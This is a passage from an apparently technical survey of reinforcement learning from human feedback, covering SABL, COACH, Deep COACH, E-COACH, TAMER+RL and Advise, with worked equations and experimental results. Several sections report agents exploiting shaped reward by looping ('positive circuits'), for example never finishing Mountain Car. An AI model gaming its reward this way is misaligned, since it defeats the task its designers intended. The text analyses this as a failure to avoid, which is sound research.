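In this account, a learner should not update when feedback is missing. The action-signalling learner in the dog experiments followed the same rule because it treated a signal of 0 as equally likely whether the action was correct or not, even though some trainers stay silent on purpose.

### SABL: learning from silence

Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them for bad behaviour. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) builds such habits into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which first appeared in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). *Policy Shaping* uses a similar model of the trainer but learns nothing about the target policy when the trainer gives no feedback.

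SABL assumes that the trainer first decides whether an action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. One who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the likelihood of each response:

| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
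|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Suppose a dog can run in four directions, each with a probability of 0.25 of being correct, and ε is 0.05. The dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. SABL multiplies the probability of "left" by the likelihood of silence after a correct action, multiplies the other three by the likelihood after an incorrect one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ⁺ at 0.1 and μ⁻ at 0.9, the likelihoods are 0.14 and 0.86. The new probability of "left" is

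(0.14 × 0.25) / (0.14 × 0.25 + 0.86 × 0.75) = 0.05

The same silence leads to a different conclusion with other trainers:

| Trainer's strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability of "left" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

An explicit reward would have raised the probability to 0.86 with any of these trainers.

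SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance, so Loftin and colleagues also built a version, I-SABL, that infers it. Once explicit feedback has established the right move in some situations, the algorithm can see whether the trainer was silent more often after right moves or wrong ones. It then uses what it has found to interpret silence elsewhere. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest score:

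α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

The weight α is always positive. The weight β is positive if the trainer tends to stay silent after correct moves and negative if silence tends to follow mistakes. I-SABL estimates both weights from its current guess at the target policy, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

### What trainers did with silence

The researchers tested the algorithms with a cartoon dog in the middle of a screen. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to learn to run to the correct side. Trainers could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

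Across 227 training sessions, volunteers mostly rewarded the dog in 125, used both reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished in six and rarely responded in three. Some of these volunteers came from online dog-training groups, and in one of the two studies people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on reward. By contrast, Mechanical Turk workers who trained the same dog used both signals in 85 per cent of sessions and mostly rewarded in 14 per cent. An algorithm that interprets silence is therefore less useful for a general group of users.

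In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53 per cent of sessions. An algorithm that averaged the feedback as numbers and ignored silence, much like TAMER, did so in 17 per cent, and one that counted silence as a reward of 0, like Cobot, in 19 per cent. The researchers set μ⁺ equal to μ⁻ in this study, which makes silence uninformative, so SABL's advantage did not come from interpreting silence. One possible cause is that SABL counted only the last key press after each move, while the other two algorithms added up all the presses, so a trainer who hit the wrong key could correct the mistake more easily with SABL.

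The second study is the better test of learning from silence. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the same version of SABL as before. The two algorithms learned the first three-quarters of the responses at about the same speed, and then I-SABL pulled ahead. This makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what a trainer's silence means. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and many of them favoured reward, which gave I-SABL plenty of silence to learn from.

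The dog's moves did not affect where the next rat appeared, so this task had no loops and cannot show whether the trainers meant their rewards as incentives. Loftin and colleagues also ran SABL and I-SABL in a grid of 225 cells, where an agent had to learn which of 48 goals the trainer had in mind and which obstacles to avoid. With a simulated trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL identified the right policy after an average of 76 steps and only 15 explicit signals. SABL failed in most runs when it assumed a trainer who mostly rewarded, because it counted the trainer's silence as criticism when it meant approval.

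The simulated trainers followed the algorithm's own model exactly, which real people would not. The experiment still shows how an agent can learn a goal without accumulating reward. TAMER learns which moves the trainer likes. In this grid, SABL instead compared 192 complete policies, each aimed at a particular goal, so feedback on one move was evidence about the whole route. This required the designer to list the possible goals beforehand and know how to reach each one.

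Neither algorithm allows for a trainer who changes strategy. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one strategy in about 85 per cent of sessions, but this figure comes from sorting each half of a session into one of four broad types, which would miss gradual changes. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then only a random selection as the dog improved. The garden-path trainers also cut their rewards as their dog got better. With such a trainer, silence early in training means the dog has made a mistake, but later it may mean the dog no longer needs to be told it is right. An algorithm that has learned the first meaning will then start to treat silence after correct moves as evidence that they are wrong.

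## COACH: feedback as a comment on current behaviour

SABL and TAMER assume that trainers hold every action to a fixed standard, so the tenth correct turn should get the same response as the first. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, James MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people instead compare an action with what the agent has been doing, and called this policy-dependent feedback.

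Earlier experiments had given some evidence of this, because the people training Cobot and the virtual dogs gave less reward as time went on. But fatigue could also explain the decline, so MacGlashan and colleagues designed a test in which everyone rated the same step at the same point in training.

### One step after three histories

Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without walking on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long route around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three. After every step, participants rated it on a slider like the one in Ho and colleagues' experiments, here scored from −50 to 50.

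Each dog made the trip three times, following a program that ignored the feedback. On the third trip every dog behaved like an "alright" one, so only the first two trips differed between groups. The researchers compared the ratings that people gave to the first step of the third trip:

| Group | First two trips | Third trip | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
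| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group's ratings differed significantly from those of the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01 for each), which did not differ significantly from each other. The dog's history therefore changed both the sign and the size of the feedback, which fatigue cannot explain. An algorithm designed around one correct rating for this step would have received contradictory data from the three groups.

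The paper does not state how many people took part, and opinions within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. The word "bad" may have lowered people's expectations before the dog moved. Some people in the improving group may have rewarded the dog because it seemed to respond to their earlier punishment. Both possibilities are consistent with policy-dependent feedback, but neither requires trainers to estimate how much better the step was than the dog's usual one.

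### How an advantage changes as the agent learns

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), as a model of this feedback. Suppose a dog at a junction can cross a flowerbed, take a long path or take a short path, and that these choices lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The advantage of each choice depends on what the dog usually does:

| The dog's usual choice | Advantage of flowerbed | Advantage of long path | Advantage of short path |
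|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Long path | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Short path | −6 | −3 | 0 |

This matches three strategies that behaviour analysts teach to animal trainers. One is diminishing returns, in which the trainer gives less reward for a good action as the learner adopts it. If the dog crosses the flowerbed half the time and takes the short path the other half, V is 5, so the short path's advantage has fallen from +6 to +3. The advantage reaches 0 when the dog always takes the short path. The trainer can then stop giving rewards without announcing that training is over.

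Another strategy, differential feedback, gives larger signals for larger improvements. A dog that usually crosses the flowerbed earns +6 for switching to the short path and +3 for switching to the long one.

The trainer can also reward the long path while it is an improvement and punish it once the dog knows the short one. MacGlashan and colleagues called this policy shaping, though it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name. It lets a trainer encourage progress even if the dog never tries the best action early on. TAMER would have to change its prediction for the long path from positive to negative, whereas a learner that interprets feedback as an advantage can treat both signals as correct when the trainer gave them.

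### From the policy gradient to the trainer's signal

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which adjusts the policy directly using a standard method called the policy gradient. A different algorithm with the same acronym, in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), learns from advice to increase or decrease an action.

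Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The agent wants to change θ so as to raise its expected return, J. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, and up to a scaling factor it is

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

E is an average over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely, and Q(s, a) is the weight on that change.

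Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so changes in θ that make some actions likelier must make others less likely. Averaged over the policy's own choices, ∇ log π(a|s) is therefore zero, and multiplying it by V(s), which is the same for every action in the state, still gives zero. The gradient becomes

∇J = E[A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

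In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected they turned out. In COACH the trainer is the critic. The human signal f replaces the advantage, and after each action the agent applies

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the learning rate. The agent needs neither a reward model nor a value function.

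Suppose a robot can turn left or right at a junction, and θ holds one preference for each, both starting at 0. The probability of turning left is

π(left) = e^θL / (e^θL + e^θR)

which is 0.5 at the start. When the robot turns left, ∇ log π(left) is 1 − π(left) for the left preference and −π(right) for the right one, or 0.5 and −0.5. With α at 1 and a reward of 1, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of turning left rises to 0.73. Two further signals have these effects:

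| Action and signal | Left preference | Right preference | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left, +1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Left, +1 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |
| Right, −1 | 1.59 | −1.59 | 0.96 |

The second reward changes the policy less than the first, because the robot already turns left most of the time. Punishing the now unusual right turn changes the preferences more. If the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and the preferences don't change.

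If f equals the advantage on average, COACH follows the gradient of the return on the task the trainer has in mind. With suitable learning rates, it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof also works if f equals Q(s, a) minus any number that depends only on the state. A trainer could therefore add the same amount of praise to every action at a junction without changing the average direction of learning. Individual updates would still be noisy, because a robot that is praised for every action becomes more likely to repeat the one it happened to take first.

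Feedback that matches the true advantage also removes the agent's incentive to walk in circles for reward. Under the agent's current policy, the average advantage of its actions is zero in every state, so it cannot expect to gain reward by continuing to follow that policy. If it habitually walks in circles, those steps bring no reward on average, even if the trainer once approved of them.

### Three kinds of simulated feedback

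To compare COACH with Q-learning and TAMER, the researchers used a grid of eight by five cells, with the start and the goal at two corners of the same long edge. The goal was worth 5, and each of the six cells directly between the corners cost 1, so the agent had to learn to go round them. A program supplied feedback in three ways:

- Task feedback gave only the +5 and the −1s.
- Action feedback also gave +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy.
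- Improvement feedback gave the exact advantage of each move under the agent's current policy.

The researchers ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable when signals also reached earlier moves |
| Action | Failed, avoiding the goal to collect reward | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
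| Improvement | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the comparison cannot show which would suit a person. COACH did, however, tolerate feedback it wasn't designed for better than the others. The improvement feedback was also more accurate than any human's could be, because the program giving it could read the agent's policy. The version of TAMER in this test only loosely matched the original. According to the published formula, it added each signal to a running total instead of adjusting a prediction towards it.

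### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller that sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each signal to the action from six steps earlier, a delay of 0.198 seconds. It also spread the signal over older actions with an eligibility trace, a running total, e, of past gradients that fades at a rate λ:

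e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

For signals of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action taken one second before the latest one in the trace got about a fifth as much credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and an action taken a minute before the latest one still got more than four-fifths as much. The trainer could so use one button to comment on a single movement and another to comment on a long sequence.

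The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time spent checking it:

- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- hiding from the ball by backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours by combining simpler ones. To get the robot to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, taught the same routine with the cylinder, and then put both objects in view. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure, as animal trainers do. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reward the whole journey. Afterwards the robot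 drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not these two. It forgot parts of the ball routine while learning the cylinder routine, and it could not use one signal to credit a long journey. A COACH researcher did the training, using techniques that suit COACH, so the results show what an expert could do with the algorithm, not how it would perform with the public.

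The researchers then set up a case in which rewarding a behaviour made TAMER abandon it. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still until the trainer gave it a single reward, and then it drove forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts an approval of 3 for staying still and 2 for driving forward. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for staying still, the prediction for staying still falls, and if it falls below 2 the robot drives off. In COACH, any positive signal for staying still makes staying still more likely.

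### Deep COACH in Minecraft

COACH's policy for the TurtleBot relied on hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam and colleagues replaced these with a neural network that learned from the screen in Minecraft, a three-dimensional building game. As in Deep TAMER, human feedback trained only the last layers.

Deep COACH stored each signal with up to ten of the steps that led to it and reused these windows for later updates. To account for changes in the policy since then, it weighted each stored action by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The weighting does not correct for changes in the trainer's standard, so old praise for a clumsy detour still counts as praise even if the trainer would now punish it.

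In COACH's update, an action with a probability of 0.999 has a gradient of only 0.001, so punishing it has almost no effect. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get "locked" into repeating one action whatever the feedback, though they suspected a different cause, the direct mapping from many image features to a few actions. To keep feedback effective, Deep COACH also adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to equal. Because the agent always takes the most probable action, a few signals can then visibly change what it does.

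Two of the researchers trained agents in a room of ten by ten cells with a gold block in the middle. In one task the agent had to walk to the block. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few episodes, while the original COACH did not. Deep TAMER needed many more feedback signals before its behaviour began to change.

In the other task the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. A programmed reward at each corner would not have taught this, because the agent could have stayed in one corner and collected the reward repeatedly. Deep COACH learned to patrol, though a few times it cut across the room before correcting itself. Deep TAMER stopped often on its way round, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned.

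Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training for each task. On the walk to the block, most early signals were punishments, the reverse of what Sophie's trainers did. Feedback became rarer as the agents improved, as COACH's theory predicts, but these trainers knew the theory. The researchers ran the first task only five times and the second only three, and left tests with ordinary users for later.

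### What E-COACH can learn from

A designer cannot know in advance what kind of feedback a trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues therefore studied three kinds: the immediate reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the target policy, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy with the first two because it has no discount factor.

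Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then another of 10, or right for an immediate 10. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task's γ is below 0.6.

Their version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and its trace does not fade within an episode:

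e ← e + ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γ^t f e

E-COACH counts each signal towards every earlier action in the episode, so an action's gradient is multiplied by the discounted sum of the signals that follow it. If the signals are rewards, this sum is the return, and E-COACH follows the ordinary policy gradient. If they are advantages, the later ones average to zero, leaving only the action's own advantage. Shah and colleagues used this to prove that E-COACH converges with both kinds of feedback, though possibly to a local optimum.

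Their proof for 1-or-0 feedback assumes that a perfect agent earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on without end, which no other policy can beat. That assumption fails if reaching the goal ends the episode, because the rewards stop too. In Kermitbot's maze, with γ at 0.99, 19 correct moves to the water earn about 17.4, while a robot that alternates forever between a correct step and a step back earns about 50. E-COACH is vulnerable to this positive circuit because it goes back to adding signals up. COACH treats a signal as a comment on one action if its trace fades at once, but as a reward for everything that came before if the trace never fades.

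Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well algorithms other than COACH learn from advantage feedback. Q-learning performed poorly with it in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid but appeared to converge in a ten-by-ten grid used by Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues could not say in general how Q-learning or TAMER would respond, because advantage feedback changes whenever the policy does.

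### Whether trainers report an advantage

The dog experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the current policy than that it matches the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, yet people in the steady group punished it. If feedback followed the advantage, the degrading group would have been the harshest, because its dog had got worse, but its average rating was slightly milder than the steady group's. These trainers seem to have compared the dog with the target as well as with its own past. Trainers in Ho and colleagues' study also kept giving some reward for correct steps to a dog that had walked perfectly for a week.

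A true advantage is also hard to judge, because Q(s, a) assumes the agent will follow its current policy after the action. Suppose a robot turns into a shorter corridor but always gets stuck at the far end. Until it learns to get past that point, the turn has a negative advantage. A trainer who knows the corridor is shorter will probably praise the turn anyway. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer would have to look inside the learner to give an exact advantage, and that in practice people estimate its policy by watching it act.

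Exact numbers may not matter much if the trainer gets the sign right. Deep COACH accepts only +1, 0 and −1, so the trainer chooses the direction of each update but has little control over its size. However, the convergence proof no longer applies exactly. A trainer who praises the turn into the corridor gets even the sign wrong relative to the robot's current policy. That praise may still be the more useful signal for teaching, because the robot has to enter the corridor before it can learn what to do at the end.

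Trainers also differ from one another, so no single interpretation is likely to suit them all. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) suggests building algorithms that work out which kind of feedback a person is giving and adapt to it. *Pref-GUIDE* handles a trainer's changing standard more simply. It converts ratings into comparisons, but only between moments close together in time, when the standard is less likely to have changed. It does this without assuming that the ratings are advantages.

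### When the trainer stops praising

COACH ignores silence from the trainer, as the 2009 version of TAMER did. A satisfied trainer can therefore stop giving feedback, but cannot criticize a move by withholding reward. The trainer can resume if the agent starts making mistakes, so training and use need not be separate phases.

With a trainer who mostly rewards, like many of SABL's volunteers, COACH would still learn from the rewards, since making one action more likely makes the others less likely. But it would learn nothing at the moment of a mistake if the trainer stayed silent. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the agent would treat silence as approval and told others that it would treat silence as criticism. To do well, the agent had to adjust its interpretation to match those instructions, and COACH has no mechanism for doing this.

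### Other signals that depend on competence

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) extends the argument beyond human trainers, arguing that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. An example is a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for reaching situations that the agent cannot yet predict. The bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with them, much as a trainer's praise does. Treating such a signal as a fixed reward might make learning unstable, because the signal keeps changing as the agent learns.

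Bahrpeyma leaves open whether this causes instability in practice. The analogy is also limited, because a curiosity bonus is usually positive and may have nothing to do with the task, whereas an advantage averages zero over the agent's own actions and measures progress on the task. COACH's convergence guarantee would therefore not carry over if the bonus replaced f in its update. The analogy is stronger for signals that compare one course of action with another, and people's preferences between clips of behaviour may also reflect advantage.

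## Adding human signals to a programmed reward

A human trainer can help an agent learn faster even when the task already has a programmed reward. Agents trained with TAMER learn quickly, but agents trained on environment reward can end up behaving better. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to get both advantages with an approach they called TAMER+RL. ("MDP reward" is their term for environment reward.) They described human reward as rich in information but flawed, because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Environment reward is flawless by definition, since it determines what counts as good behaviour, but it may give the agent very little information until the task ends.

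Sophie the kitchen robot had already received both human and environment reward, and its algorithm maximized their total. In TAMER+RL, by contrast, only environment reward defines success. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), describes the model of the trainer's approval as "guidance but not an objective".

### Four ways to combine approval and value

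Knox and Stone's agents used Sarsa to learn Q(s, a) from environment reward and took Ĥ(s, a) from a TAMER model. A weight β set how much Ĥ counted.

| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), both for choosing actions and for learning |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only for choosing actions |
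| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose using Q |

Reward shaping changes what the agent optimizes, so it can bring back positive circuits. In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1. Suppose β is 1 and the model predicts an average approval of 1.5 per step while the car rocks back and forth in the valley. Each step then gives a net reward of 0.5, and without discounting, the agent does best by never reaching the top.

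Q augmentation looks similar, but it leaves the objective alone if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. Its learning rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)]

where a′ is the next action. The updates average out to zero only when Q′ correctly predicts the return from environment reward. Ĥ therefore supplies a first guess, and Q learns to cancel whatever is wrong with it. An agent that estimates Q from a limited set of features may not be able to cancel the errors completely.

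With action biasing and control sharing, Q is based only on environment reward, but a constant β would keep biasing the agent's choices towards the trainer's. Knox and Stone therefore multiplied β by 0.98 after every episode for all the methods except Q augmentation. For example, if Q is −100 for pushing the car left and −98 for pushing it right, and the predicted approval is 1 for left and −1 for right, then action biasing with β at 10 gives totals of −90 and −108, so the agent pushes left. After 114 episodes β has fallen below 1, and the agent pushes right if the estimates haven't changed.

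Fading also eventually removes the human reward from a shaped reward, but by then it is part of the learned Q values and the agent has to unlearn it. The weight falls only when an episode ends, so a car caught in a loop might never reach the next reduction unless the program cuts the episode short.

### Human training first, reinforcement learning afterwards

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone used two frozen reward models, chosen from those of 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. One came from a trainer whose agent performed near the middle of the group, and the other from the trainer whose agent performed best. They tested eight combinations, including the four in the table, in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes each. The baselines were Sarsa alone and a TAMER agent that only followed the frozen model.

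Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods collected more than the TAMER agent that followed the best trainer's model. The benefit went beyond a faster start, since Sarsa didn't reach the final performance of most of the successful combinations even when Knox and Stone gave it 1,000 episodes instead of 500.

The worst methods changed the learner's structure, either by giving it Ĥ as an extra input or by adding "do what TAMER would do" to its list of actions. Potential-based shaping, a theoretically safer way to add reward, had little effect. It rewards the agent only for changes in a quantity φ(s), here the highest approval the model predicted in each state. Knox and Stone concluded that human reward mostly carries information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states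 are better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

Sarsa alone did best when every Q-value started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. With human guidance, it almost always did better when the values started at about −120. From an optimistic start, the value of any action the car tries can only fall. Guidance makes the car try good actions first, so their values drop below those of the bad actions it hasn't tried.

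In 2012 Knox and Stone repeated the Mountain Car comparison for the four named methods and added cart pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The environment reward was +1 for every step the pole stayed up, and one of the researchers trained the reward model.

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Beat both baselines, over the run and at the end | Beat both baselines, over the run and at the end |
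| Control sharing | Beat both baselines, over the run and at the end | Beat both baselines, over the run and at the end |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa, and beat TAMER at the end | Beat both baselines, but by significantly less |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa, and beat TAMER at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa |

These results are for the best weight tested, which a designer would not know in advance, so Knox and Stone also compared the methods over a range of weights. They looked at how badly each method did at its worst weight, how many weights helped, and whether any weight worked for both tasks. The ranking stayed the same, with action biasing and control sharing ahead of Q augmentation, and with reward shaping last. Methods did better the more directly they steered the agent's choices and the less they interfered with the learning of Q.

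These results support using human reward to guide early choices, though they come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The case against adding human reward to the programmed reward permanently rests more on theory and earlier work with positive circuits than on this experiment, because Knox and Stone gradually reduced the weight of human reward in reward shaping too. Even with this reduction, reward shaping was the weakest of the four methods.

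More recent experiments also show that it is hard to choose a weight for human feedback in the reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot's reward included feedback decoded from an observer's brain activity. A weight of 0.3 worked best. At 0.4 and above, the robot improved early, then levelled off or got worse, and its movements became too cautious. In a similar set-up in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the best weight was 0.7, the highest of the three tested.

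### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A weight that falls after every episode suits a trainer who has finished before reinforcement learning starts. If the trainer can step in at any time, the program has to raise the weight when they do, and only for the situations they are teaching. Knox and Stone did this with a trace, e, for each feature of the state and action. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of the active features rise, up to a maximum of 1. At other times all the traces decay. The weight is

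β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …)/(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where f₁, f₂ and so on measure how active each feature is now, and c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose two features are equally active, one with a trace of 1 and the other with a trace of 0. Then β is half of c. For action biasing in Mountain Car c was 100, so β would be 50.

The trainer's influence rises gradually because an agent that obeyed a new trainer immediately would drop everything it had learned from environment reward before the trainer could approve the good parts. Control sharing also makes the agent harder to judge, because switching between two policies makes its behaviour erratic.

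One of the researchers trained some agents from the first episode and others after they had practised alone for 20 episodes in Mountain Car or 25 in cart pole. Both methods did better than Sarsa on both tasks. Even in the least clear-cut case, control sharing with late training on cart pole, the agents earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer knew the algorithm.

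Training from the start brought the most reward overall. To test whether a trainer who arrives late should wipe the agent's memory and start over, Knox and Stone compared agents over equal numbers of episodes, counted from the moment training began. Agents with earlier practice did better in three of the four comparisons and about as well in the other, although they had received fewer episodes of training. So what an agent learns before the trainer arrives is worth keeping.

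### Advise: how likely is this action to be right?

The weight β sets how much the trainer's approval counts relative to environment reward, but the trainer's key presses don't determine what β should be. Griffith and colleagues avoided this weighting in *Policy Shaping*. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", and calculates the probability that the action is the best one.

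It needs one number about the trainer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any labels arrived, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8 and Δ at 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same result as twelve "right" and ten "wrong", because each "wrong" label cancels one "right" label.

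Advise then multiplies the feedback's probability for each action by the agent's own. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action and uses them to estimate how likely each action is to be best. They also assumed that each state has only one best action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Suppose the choice is between left, with Δ at 2, and right, with no labels. The feedback gives left a probability of 0.94 and right 0.06. If the agent's own experience gives left only 0.3, the products are 0.28 and 0.04, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives left a probability of 0.87. If further experience lowers the agent's own probability for left to 0.02, the combined probability falls to 0.25.

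Human influence therefore fades as the agent becomes more certain of its own estimates, without a preset schedule. The labels never enter the reward, so the agent cannot collect extra reward from them by repeating a loop of actions. In Bahrpeyma's classification of shaping methods, this makes policy shaping a form of guidance used alongside the reward, whereas TAMER replaces the reward.

### Advise against the other methods

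Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. Frogger had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program acted as the trainer so the researchers could control how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right.

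The scores below compare each agent's total reward over 300 episodes with that of an agent without feedback, relative to the maximum possible. A negative score means the agent earned less reward with feedback than without it. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first, then the Frogger score.

| Method | Always given, always right | Always given, 55% right | Given 10% of the time, always right | Given half the time, 80% right |
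|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

The published table prints the settings of the two middle conditions the other way round, but the paper's text supports the order here. This order is also more plausible, because labels that are right 55 per cent of the time are close to coin flips, so Advise should gain almost nothing from them.

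Advise was best or close to it in every condition except the last one in Pac-Man, where action biasing and reward shaping both scored higher. Its main advantage was that bad feedback did it little harm. Reward shaping also caused agents to get stuck in loops. In Frogger, the agent could loop forever if the feedback reward was above 1, so the researchers had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

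The comparison favours Advise in some ways. The researchers gave Advise the true value of C in every condition, but they tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and left them unchanged. They argued that a designer who knew C would still not have known how to set the other methods' parameters. The simulated trainer also made random mistakes of exactly the kind Advise assumes. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers added a small penalty to all but one so that the assumption of a single best action would hold.

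They then enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars, which gave 33,360 states. Advise still helped, but the other three methods, with their old settings, hardly affected learning because their influence faded too soon for such a large task.

### When C is wrong

If C is set too low, Advise wastes good feedback. With C at 0.55 and Δ at 2, Advise estimates only a 0.60 probability that the action is right, compared with 0.94 when C is 0.8. When Griffith and colleagues set C this low for a trainer who was right 80 per cent of the time, the agent learned about as slowly as one without feedback.

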